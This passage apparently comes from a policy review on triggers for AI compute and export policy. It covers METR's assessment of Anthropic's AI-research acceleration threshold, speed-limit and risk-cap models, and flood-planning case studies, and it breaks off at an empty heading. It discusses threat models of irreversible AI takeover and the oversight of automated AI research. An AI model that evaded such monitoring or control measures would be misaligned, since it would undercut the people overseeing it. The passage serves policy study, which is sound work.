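The commenter nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page whose later comments respond to METR's report. The comment points out that OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful answers. Nobody credited that change to AI researchers. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, perhaps because the same technique reached it late. An April analysis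 by the research group Epoch AI makes this more plausible. It found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, whose scores were rising two to three times as fast as those of other models.

In 2027, Anthropic's pace should settle near the new level if it was catching up on a technique, but keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. An official could write down both predictions now and check them in the summer. METR may already have seen evidence that shows which explanation is right, but the redactions prevent anyone else from weighing it.

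Less complete measures also point upward. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on a single task with a clear score.

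In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. On the logarithmic scale they used, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

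gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary events could explain most of this. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog like that would produce a steep drop in loss without any help from AI researchers. It would also run out, so a slower fall in 2027 would support gw's account. Loss can miss progress as well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

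METR's November update on AI capabilities contains the clearest evidence on the other side. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers have used reinforcement learning to improve AI at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody can quickly tell whether the choice was good.

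These findings are more compatible than they first appear, because a company can progress faster when AI writes code and runs experiments quickly, even if people still supply nearly all the new ideas. On that interpretation, research has sped up but full automation is some way off, and how far off depends on whether models learn to choose good research directions. The evidence is easily strong enough to open a review of compute policy, but it supports expensive action less strongly because the two most dramatic readings have plausible ordinary explanations.

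### Working backwards from the lead time

A trigger is useful only if officials can finish responding before the signpost reaches the critical level, the point at which the old policy fails. For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate:

*Trigger = critical level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose the critical level is reached when an AI system can reliably complete, on its own, software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours. If the government needs 12 months to respond and task length doubles every four months, it will double three times during the response. The trigger therefore has to be set at one eighth of the critical level, which is 20 hours. Officials would have to start responding when AI could complete tasks that take a person two and a half days, and many people would call that premature.

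Suppose policymakers need twelve months to respond, and the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four months. They therefore set the trigger three doublings before the point at which the response must be in place. If task length then starts doubling every two months, those three doublings take only six months, and the response comes six months late.

| Task length doubles every | Trigger needed for 12 months' warning | Warning if the trigger stays at 20 hours |
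|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 57 hours | 24 months |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 12 months |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 9 months |
| 2 months | 2.5 hours | 6 months |

Anthropic's Mythos preview could handle three-hour tasks in May 2026, which is past the 2.5-hour trigger in the last row, so a government that feared two-month doubling would have had to start by then. Officials should therefore also set a trigger on the doubling time, and recalculate everything else if it drops below, say, three months.

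Slow measurement also reduces warning time. METR's team arrived at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, twelve weeks later. An indicator that doubles every four months rises by about 60 per cent in that time. Between annual reports, it could rise eightfold. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments are too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

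Officials can set a higher action trigger if they prepare in advance. Suppose eight of the 12 months are needed to draft rules and train inspectors, and four to put the rules into effect. The review trigger stays at 20 hours and starts the preparation, but officials can set the action trigger at 80 hours, half the critical level. By then they will have eight more months of evidence on whether the trend is real. If task length instead doubles every two months, the preparation will be only half done when it reaches 80 hours, and officials will have two months before the critical level to put the rules into effect, which takes four.

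### False alarms and misses

Early triggers produce false alarms, and late ones miss real dangers. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Acting when it is not costs *C_false*, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_false*. Failing to act when the danger is real costs *C_miss*, so waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *C_miss*. Acting is cheaper when:

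*p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)*

In the simplest version of the Malaysian sale, refusing needlessly lost 1 unit and approving wrongly lost 9. The official should refuse when *p* exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, the same threshold that the expected values gave. A review involves a much smaller loss. If that loss is 0.1 units, and skipping a needed review loses 4.9, she should hold one whenever *p* is above 2 per cent.

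How much a signpost should change *p* depends on how often the signpost is wrong. Suppose an adviser puts *p*, the chance of a fast future, at 10 per cent, and a signpost would pass its trigger in 80 per cent of fast futures and 20 per cent of slower ones. Out of 1,000 futures, 100 are fast and produce 80 alarms, while the 900 slower ones produce 180. Only 80 of the 260 alarms come from fast futures, so after an alarm she should raise *p* to about 31 per cent.

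In the earlier regret table, Open sales had the best expected payoff when *p* was below 20 per cent, the Adaptive policy when it was between 20 and about 43 per cent, and Tight controls above that. After one alarm, this adviser would therefore switch from Open to Adaptive. A second alarm from an independent signpost with the same error rates would raise *p* to 64 per cent, and she would switch to Tight.

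METR's assessment and Anthropic's announcements about its own progress both draw on Anthropic's data, so an official who counted them as two separate warnings would tighten controls based on little more than one piece of evidence. A count of smuggled chips or a fall in OpenAI's loss would be more independent evidence, though neither measures quite the same thing.

The costs also change with experience. Mengesha notes that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen. A ministry that has closed a market over a false alarm will struggle to persuade exporters the next time, so *C_false* includes some of the cost of future misses. The same rule applies to loosening policy. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI might justify a review of whether AI is fizzling, but relaxing export controls on that basis would risk exporting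 chips that nobody can recall.

### Reassessment triggers or trip wires?

Sarma and colleagues seem to give conflicting advice about triggers. They recommend concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, and suggest that governments revise their assumptions about long timelines once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects alone or have substantially automated more than half of AI research. But later in the review they caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

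Most of the conflict between the recommendation and the warning disappears once review triggers are separated from action triggers, because the recommendation concerns reassessing policy, while the warning concerns committing in advance to a particular response. But one reason given for the warning could support the opposite conclusion. The reason is that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone, even though AI systems passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years. This may show that milestones are poor guides to action. It may also show that policy tends not to change when nobody has committed in advance to changing it.

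Automatic action has a further problem in export control because buyers respond to the rule. If Chinese developers knew that a certain reading would close the rental market, they would sign long contracts as the reading approached, and exporters would hurry to deliver. A secret trigger would prevent the rush, but then nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had followed it.

The case for precommitment is that officials under pressure tend to find reasons to wait, because an exporter's losses from a new control are immediate and easy to identify while the danger is still a forecast. When officials choose the threshold a year ahead, they do not yet know which exporters will lose sales.

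A default can provide some of this benefit without a full trip wire. When the signpost passes its trigger, a prepared measure takes effect after 60 days unless a named official cancels it and publishes her reasons. She can still cancel the measure if circumstances warrant, but doing nothing no longer keeps the old policy in place. Because some alarms will be false, the measure should be narrow and should expire unless officials renew it.

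### Filing plans in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for a scenario, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the time-stamped plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

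He supports the idea with experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each player doubts that the others will pay. Published plans can reduce the doubt about what everyone else will do, although they cannot locate the threshold.

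For compute policy, one scenario might be a company announcing that it has automated its research. BIS might plan to pause certain export licences, a cloud provider to identify its largest customers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the new models. Comparing these plans before any such announcement might reveal that all three organizations were counting on the same few model testers.

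Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public compute or eligibility for government contracts. Participants might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. He expects companies to resist, because vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He also warns that without steady funding, monitoring of the indicators will be reduced to periodic check-ins that provide no warning.

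The registry suits domestic emergencies better than rivalry between states. The Chinese government has no reason to file an honest plan, and detailed American filings would help it prepare, so the authority would have to keep many of them confidential. The bonds also need a referee who can see the evidence and decide whether a trigger was met. Anthropic's experience with its own threshold shows that this decision can be hard.

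### When a developer judges its own threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI in Anthropic's safety policy as of July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

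In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above twofold seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to twofold.

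By November the estimates had changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the same week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought from the public evidence that the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

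The words "or expect" set the threshold early, in line with the lead-time arithmetic, but they also left the date largely to Anthropic's judgement, since outsiders cannot observe an expectation. Mid-July and the announcement are nearly four months apart, long enough for task length to double once on METR's trend. The definition is also open to dispute. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, so a strict reader who insists that AI account for the whole doubling in the pace of progress could conclude that Anthropic had not met the threshold. Cotra's reading is closer to the policy's wording. It counts total progress and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

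Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down a numerical threshold and then announcing that the company had reached it. Without that threshold, METR and Cotra would have had no standard to hold the company to. But a government that tied export licences or reporting duties to a developer's own declaration would let that company choose when the rules changed. Officials could use the same definition and make the judgement themselves, provided they saw the unredacted data. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena it. A subpoena would produce the data once, perhaps after a court fight. A reporting duty would take longer to pass but could supply new data every quarter.

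## Limits on the pace of AI development under worst-case assumptions

Even with a quarterly reporting duty, a regulator would know less about a new model than the company that trained it. Several economists have asked how she should limit the pace of development before knowing how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works. They mostly judge a rule by its worst outcome, as in maximin. Their models cover domestic developers, not chip exports, but chip policy affects how much delay a government can accept.

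### A speed limit for a developer who knows more

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between learning about a new technology by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and learning by waiting for evidence, which delays the benefits. With hindsight, they think a 2023 public letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal.

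In their model the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. In each period a developer chooses how far to scale it and cannot reduce the scale later. The developer sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. It is also more eager to scale than society is, because it captures extra gains or bears only part of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is an adaptive speed limit that caps the technology's scale in each period. Below the cap, the developer can choose any scale and pays nothing. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale the technology herself, given only what she knows, and adjusts the cap as she learns more.

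Suppose a first step of scaling gives society 1 unit of benefit if AI is safe and does 4 units of harm if AI is dangerous. A second step adds another 1 unit of benefit or another 12 of harm. The developer receives the same gains but bears half of the harm. If the regulator puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent, the first step is worth 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5 units, to society, and the second is worth 0.9 − 1.2, or −0.3. The regulator therefore allows only the first step, although the developer would take both.

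Suppose the developer then runs a private test. If the result raises the chance of danger to 40 per cent, bearing half of the harm is enough to make the developer stop, which spares society an expected loss of 1 unit. If the result raises the chance only to 25 per cent, the developer goes ahead although society would prefer it to stop. The regulator's estimate of 10 per cent already averaged over all the results the test might give, so the developer's private knowledge can improve on the expected 0.5 units but cannot reduce it.

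Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalises this. No other rule guarantees society a better expected result in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn and however strongly it favours scaling.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reached a similar rule in a model where people learn only by scaling. The regulator charges a fixed fee to start and nothing more up to a hard quota. Because the fee does not grow with scale, it gives the developer no reason to ignore bad news or stop too soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products within set limits.

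A tax that rises steadily with scale can do much worse, with no limit on the possible loss. In the worst case, the danger gives little warning, and each stage without a disaster makes the developer slightly more optimistic, just enough to pay the tax and continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. The right tax also depends on the developer. In the example, a tax of 0.4 units would deter the developer from the second step, but not a rival that expected three times the gains. The 2026 rule has no fee because the regulator in that model does not count revenue.

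### Would the regulator keep to it?

A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. Many sensible promises are not time-consistent. For example, a regulator may promise a developer faster growth next year in return for restraint now. When next year comes, she may prefer to break the promise, and a developer that expects this has little reason to hold back.

According to Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator would choose this limit at every stage anyway, so she does not have to commit to it in advance.

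That property would be valuable in Washington, where chip rules have changed often. But the theorem applies to a single regulator whose values stay the same. A new administration that cared less about the harm, or more about trade, would still have a reason to change the cap.

The theorems also take the regulator's probabilities as given and assume that the developer started with the same ones. The worst case covers what the developer knows and wants, but not the possibility that the regulator has misjudged the danger. In the example, an adviser who put the chance of danger at 5 per cent would allow both steps, while one who put it at 25 per cent would allow neither. The two would have to agree on a forecast before they could set a limit on the pace of development.

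### Four rules a government could impose

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four ways to slow AI companies:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their models and use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Compute floors.** Companies devote at least 70 per cent of compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish.
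- **A lag.** Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government limits it to, say, 1 per cent a month.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest limit and work towards the risk cap, which it thinks is best if assessors do their job well. Its worked example begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The risk cap lowers that chance to about 40 per cent. If American companies halted, China would need about a year to catch up. The group says these numbers are illustrative and highly uncertain.

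### A cap on risk and a cap on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the example to ask whether a government can promise to limit both danger and delay. A company in this model divides its compute among customers, who get 45 per cent at full speed, capability research, which gets 50, and safety research, which gets 5. The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

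*Hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) ÷ 2^(halvings from safety research)*

Gan assumes that running the current model remains dangerous during a pause, even though the pause removes the danger of further development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that only development is dangerous, so stopping ends any further risk. Under Gan's assumption, the value of a pause depends mostly on what safety research achieves in the meantime.

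Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces later hazard. Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's 40 per cent judgement that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The regulator knows only that the true productivity is at least some fraction *a* of this fitted value. She promises that the hazard will stay below 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late.

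Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down takes 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all compute on safety, because twenty times the usual compute speeds up safety research only 2.7 times. Therefore:

*Minimum months of safety research = 17.2 ÷ a*

The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of delay. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, it needs more than 34 months, so no plan can meet both the safety limit and the delay limit. Meeting both requires productivity of at least 57% of the fitted value (*a* = 0.57). Below that, the government has to accept more danger or more delay, regardless of the order in which the company does the work.

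### Learn, then replay

Under Gan's plan for keeping both promises, the company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, and capability stands still. The company then follows the original development path exactly, one year late.

This is feasible because compute doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the company has four times as much, so an eighth of its compute equals half of what it had at the start. The table shows compute in multiples of the starting amount.

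| Months into the development path | Total compute, on time | Half of it | Total compute, a year late | One eighth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 4 |

The other seven eighths can go to safety research throughout the replay. The plan meets both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. For values of *a* between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists.

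At *a* = 0.69 the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, against 75 per cent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75 per cent assumes the fitted productivity, and full speed would be more dangerous if safety research were weaker. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years because most of that value comes later, when there is far more compute. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 per cent.

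All these figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions. The thresholds for *a* do not change if full-speed risk is 5 per cent instead of 75, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. They are much more sensitive to whether lessons from early models protect later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the plan needs *a* to be at least 1.07, above the fitted productivity.

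The ceiling on the hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under the plan is 8 per cent because the plan keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

The government fixes the danger under a risk cap and the dates under compute floors, and lets the other vary. Gan compares the two policies assuming that safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value and that full-speed risk remains 75 per cent. A company that slowed down to respect the cap would finish years late and raise total risk by 20 percentage points, because the lower hazard would last for many more months. Compute floors that caused a one-year delay would reduce risk by 15 points.

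### Rivals at home and abroad

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three, which compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. They finish in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The 18-month figure is an assumption, because Gan sets the strength of competition to produce it. If one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule.

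Five AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms race when the shared risk is low and hold back when it is high. Holding back is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its internal capabilities until release, which is another argument for requiring firms to report on unreleased models.

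*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* represents a foreign rival only by the 12-month deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months, but expects China to need longer than that to catch up after an American halt, because much Chinese progress comes from imitating American models. The table applies Gan's formulas to shorter delays, with the same risk ceiling.

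| Delay the government can afford | No plan works if *a* is below | Learn-then-replay works if *a* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |

Chip controls that lengthened the lead from eight months to twelve would therefore make a domestic limit easier to keep. But treating the lead as a fixed deadline ignores the possibility that a rival would see the pause and speed up. The AI Futures Project replies that China might slow down too, and that American companies could accelerate again if China did not. Accelerating early would break the promise about risk.

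Compute growth also helps a rival that cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause. The longer the pause lasts, the more compute each country has, and the faster a secret project could reach the frozen frontier. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, longer than the year of learning but well short of the full 30 months.

### Measuring and enforcing a limit

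Assessors cannot check their estimates of hazard against experience. If the hazard is at the ceiling of 1.6 per cent a month, a company has an 82 per cent chance of getting through a year without catastrophe. At three times that hazard the chance is still 55 per cent, so a year without catastrophe is weak evidence about which estimate was right. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a hostile government could use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

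Compute is easier to measure, although better algorithms would weaken a cap on it, as they do the limit on rented chips. Auditors can check how much compute goes to customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and in the learning year a company would have to call everything it did safety research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish that work, so that competitors share any advance. It would start with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to tolerate some cheating. In Gan's scenario, the risk cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points, but if a fifth of the safety compute also advances capability, the cap raises that chance by 23.9 points.

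Any limit also depends on the agency that applies it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run mandatory tests, because the centre could not block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. A government could instead keep the limit in place until the centre finishes testing. Companies would then have a reason to want the centre well staffed, but an underfunded centre could stop safe development by testing too slowly.

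## How these methods have worked in water, flood and epidemic planning

No government appears to have used these methods to plan compute policy, so the evidence of how they work comes from other fields. London and the Netherlands have planned flood defences with adaptive pathways for more than a decade. New Zealand recommends pathways to its coastal councils, and planners on the Colorado River have used robust decision making (RDM). In 2021 RAND applied RDM to a much faster-moving problem, California's rules for reopening during the COVID-19 pandemic.

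Calling one of these cases a success can mean that officials used the method, that it changed their decisions, or that people ended up safer or better off. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues write that governments have "successfully employed" the methods, and give examples from the Colorado River to Costa Rica's climate pledge. They are not neutral judges, since Lempert helped create RDM and co-author Haasnoot led the 2013 paper on pathways. Their examples are good evidence that officials used the methods, but little evidence that the methods changed decisions or that people ended up safer or better off.

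### London moves its deadlines

England's Environment Agency and its partners published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. It covers about 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates, including the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates at Woolwich that closes when a storm pushes the sea up the river. The planners had to decide when to raise the defences and what should eventually replace the Barrier. They drew up pathways for a range of climate futures, fixed the height of each upgrade and left its date open to revision. The Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

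The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring report for the first full review, lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the walls. The limit for Barrier closures is an average of 50 a year. With more closures than that, engineers would have too little time for maintenance and the Barrier would become less reliable. Raising the walls upstream reduces closures because the river can then take higher tides with the gates open.

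Closures were a very noisy signpost. By early 2021 the Barrier had closed nearly 200 times since 1982, or about five times a year, but almost half of those closures fell in just three years. In the year to mid-2014 it closed 50 times. If the limit had applied to a single year, the walls upstream would have had to be raised half a century before the plan's 2065 deadline. Averaging over five years removes this false alarm. Outside the three worst years the count never exceeded ten, so no five-year period containing the 50 closures can average more than 18 a year.

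The Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. It also could not tell whether increases in river flows were lasting or due to chance, although 93 per cent of the flows it analysed had increased over 30 years.

The plan changed anyway. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new dates.

| | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
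| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream by | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose the Barrier's replacement or upgrade by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working by | 2070 | 2070 |

The average number of closures was far below the limit when the Agency moved these dates. It acted on a scheduled review, which used higher estimates of future sea-level rise and of today's ordinary spring tides. Both changes bring forward the year in which closures would reach 50. One indicator, the share of defences in the required condition, did miss its target of 98 per cent, having fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 per cent. The Agency moved the substandard defences up its repair list.

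The review also found that the response would take longer than planners had assumed. They had allowed 20 years from choosing a barrier to having it in operation, and now allow 30. For the downstream walls, the planning time doubled or tripled. Underestimating the lead time by that much would make most triggers come too late, but the planners discovered the error while they still had 17 years left.

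This is the best evidence in any of these cases that an adaptive plan changed a decision. It isn't conclusive, because a conventional plan might also have been revised after ten years and new climate projections. But the Agency had said from the start that the dates would change, and had already described the later options, which probably made the revision easier.

The Environment Agency has not yet made the hardest choice, which is what to do about the Thames Barrier. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading it or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together, so a barrier near Tilbury and flood storage are also still possible. The Agency will reassess the options by 2030 and choose by 2040. Monitoring continues, and in August 2026 the Agency added a summary of its 15-year review to the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100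 (TE2100)* (2023).

### The Dutch signal group

The Dutch Delta Programme, led by a commissioner who advises the government, plans the country's flood protection, freshwater supply and adaptation to extreme weather. It reassesses its main decisions every six years (Delta Programme, *The approach*). *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016), from the national environmental assessment agency PBL, recommended a group to look for relevant changes in the outside world, so that the programme would not miss something important between reassessments. The programme created one, with experts from the weather service, Deltares and other institutes. In principle, the group could prompt a change of strategy in any year.

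In its first report, in 2017, the group drew attention to a high-end scenario for sea-level rise, and in its second it warned that the rise might accelerate. The infrastructure ministry strongly doubted that such a weak signal justified research into changing existing decisions. Even so, the ministry and the commissioner agreed to start a research programme on sea-level rise.

The group's influence on that decision is disputed. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk (2022) interviewed 15 people in and around the programme for an external evaluation, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg*. Some thought the group's warning had led directly to the research, while others said the research was already planned and the group was one of many voices.

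The evaluation found that the group itself was functioning poorly. In 2018 the programme had announced eight indicators, but the group never monitored them systematically. Members did much of the work as a favour, because their institutes could claim at most €10,000 for each of them, and only for additional tasks. Two thirds of the people who answered a survey of the programme's community did not know the group, and one interviewee called it the best-kept secret in The Hague. Only 152 people replied, about 4 per cent of those invited, so the exact share is unreliable. But people who follow the programme closely were probably the most likely to reply, which would mean that the true share who did not know the group is higher.

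Nobody interviewed thought the programme could do without a warning function. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk recommended a small core group with a larger pool of experts, a proper secretariat and a wider range of subjects. They also thought the group could skip its annual report when it had nothing to say. The programme adopted some of these recommendations. According to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group*, institutes for social research and public health have since joined the group. Petersen now chairs it, and a contributor to his evaluation is a core member, so somebody else should judge whether the changes worked. The latest list of signals, Deltaprogramma (2024), includes climate tipping points and the programme's own use of foresight.

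The research programme took six years and finished in June 2026. The minister described its results to parliament in *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). Researchers tested the country's defences against fixed rises in sea level of between half a metre and five metres, without assuming when each would occur. They chose this design in 2019 because official climate scenarios change often. Climate scientists were revising the emissions scenarios again by the time the programme finished, but the minister could reply that the findings still held and that only the dates might change. The programme is a real example of the main advantage claimed for pathway planning, that its findings remain valid when forecasts are revised.

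Using fixed amounts of sea level rise also produced usable tipping points. Once the sea has risen about 0.4 metres, the drainage sluices at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, will depend entirely on pumps. Those on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, will do so at 0.8 to 1 metre. The existing approach to flood protection can technically cope with a rise of at least 3 metres. The big storm barriers will first need replacing because of their age, before sea level rise makes it necessary.

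In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, delivered the programme's second six-yearly review and said carrying on as before was not an option. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he wants spending to rise from about 1 per cent of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 per cent. The measures include new pumps at IJmuiden, which the broadcaster NOS priced at around €2 billion, and early preparations to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam.

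The minister's letter in June was much calmer than the September review by the commissioner, Verdaas, but the two mostly concern different problems. The letter is reassuring about dikes and barriers, while Verdaas is most worried about fresh water and land use. The minister agrees that the water will inevitably become saltier and that some land use must change.

The programme recommended a change of strategy, and a signal may have prompted the research that informed it. The group first warned about sea level in 2017, nine years before the review and five years before ChatGPT was released.

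### The Colorado and the Hutt

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the large dams on the Colorado River, worked with the seven states that share the water to find strategies to make them less vulnerable to shortage. The resulting 2012 Basin Study tested the river's existing operations against thousands of simulated combinations of flow and demand. Lempert and colleagues count this collaboration among the successful uses of RDM.

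The river's best-known triggers come from a separate set of operating rules that the government adopted in 2007. Under those rules, Arizona and Nevada receive less water if Lake Mead is forecast to start the year below 1,075 feet. In August 2021 the forecast fell below that level, the Bureau declared the river's first shortage, and the cuts took effect the following January. The trigger worked as intended, but the cuts were too small, and by June 2022 the Bureau was asking the states for further savings several times as large. The 2007 rules cover operations only through 2026, and the states have spent years arguing about who should give up water under the rules that replace them.

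New Zealand's environment ministry made pathways the basis of its 2017 guidance on coastal hazards, and kept them in a new edition in 2024. *Decision-making in our uncertain world* (Curran, Wreford and Logan, 2023), a guide for practitioners, gives the example of a council planning for a coastal area that could not tolerate a sea-level rise of 0.8 metres. The council begins to discuss its options when the rise reaches a signal at 0.2 metres, and must have chosen its next action by a trigger at 0.5 metres. At the rate the sea has risen in the Thames estuary since 1990, 3.6 millimetres a year, each 0.3-metre step from signal to trigger and from trigger to limit would take 83 years. At ten times that rate, each step would still take eight years.

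Planners used this method on the Hutt River, near Wellington. They shortlisted three actions against flooding, combined them into six pathways and compared the pathways' costs and flexibility. They rejected the first option as too expensive in the short term and presented two others to the community. The councils chose one, to be reviewed after ten years or when a trigger is reached, whichever comes first. Possible triggers include heavier rainfall, a fall in the level of protection, and signs that residents can no longer cope with repeated floods. The analysis seems to have influenced the choice, at least by ruling out the first option, but it is too early to know whether anyone will act on the triggers.

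### California's reopening rules

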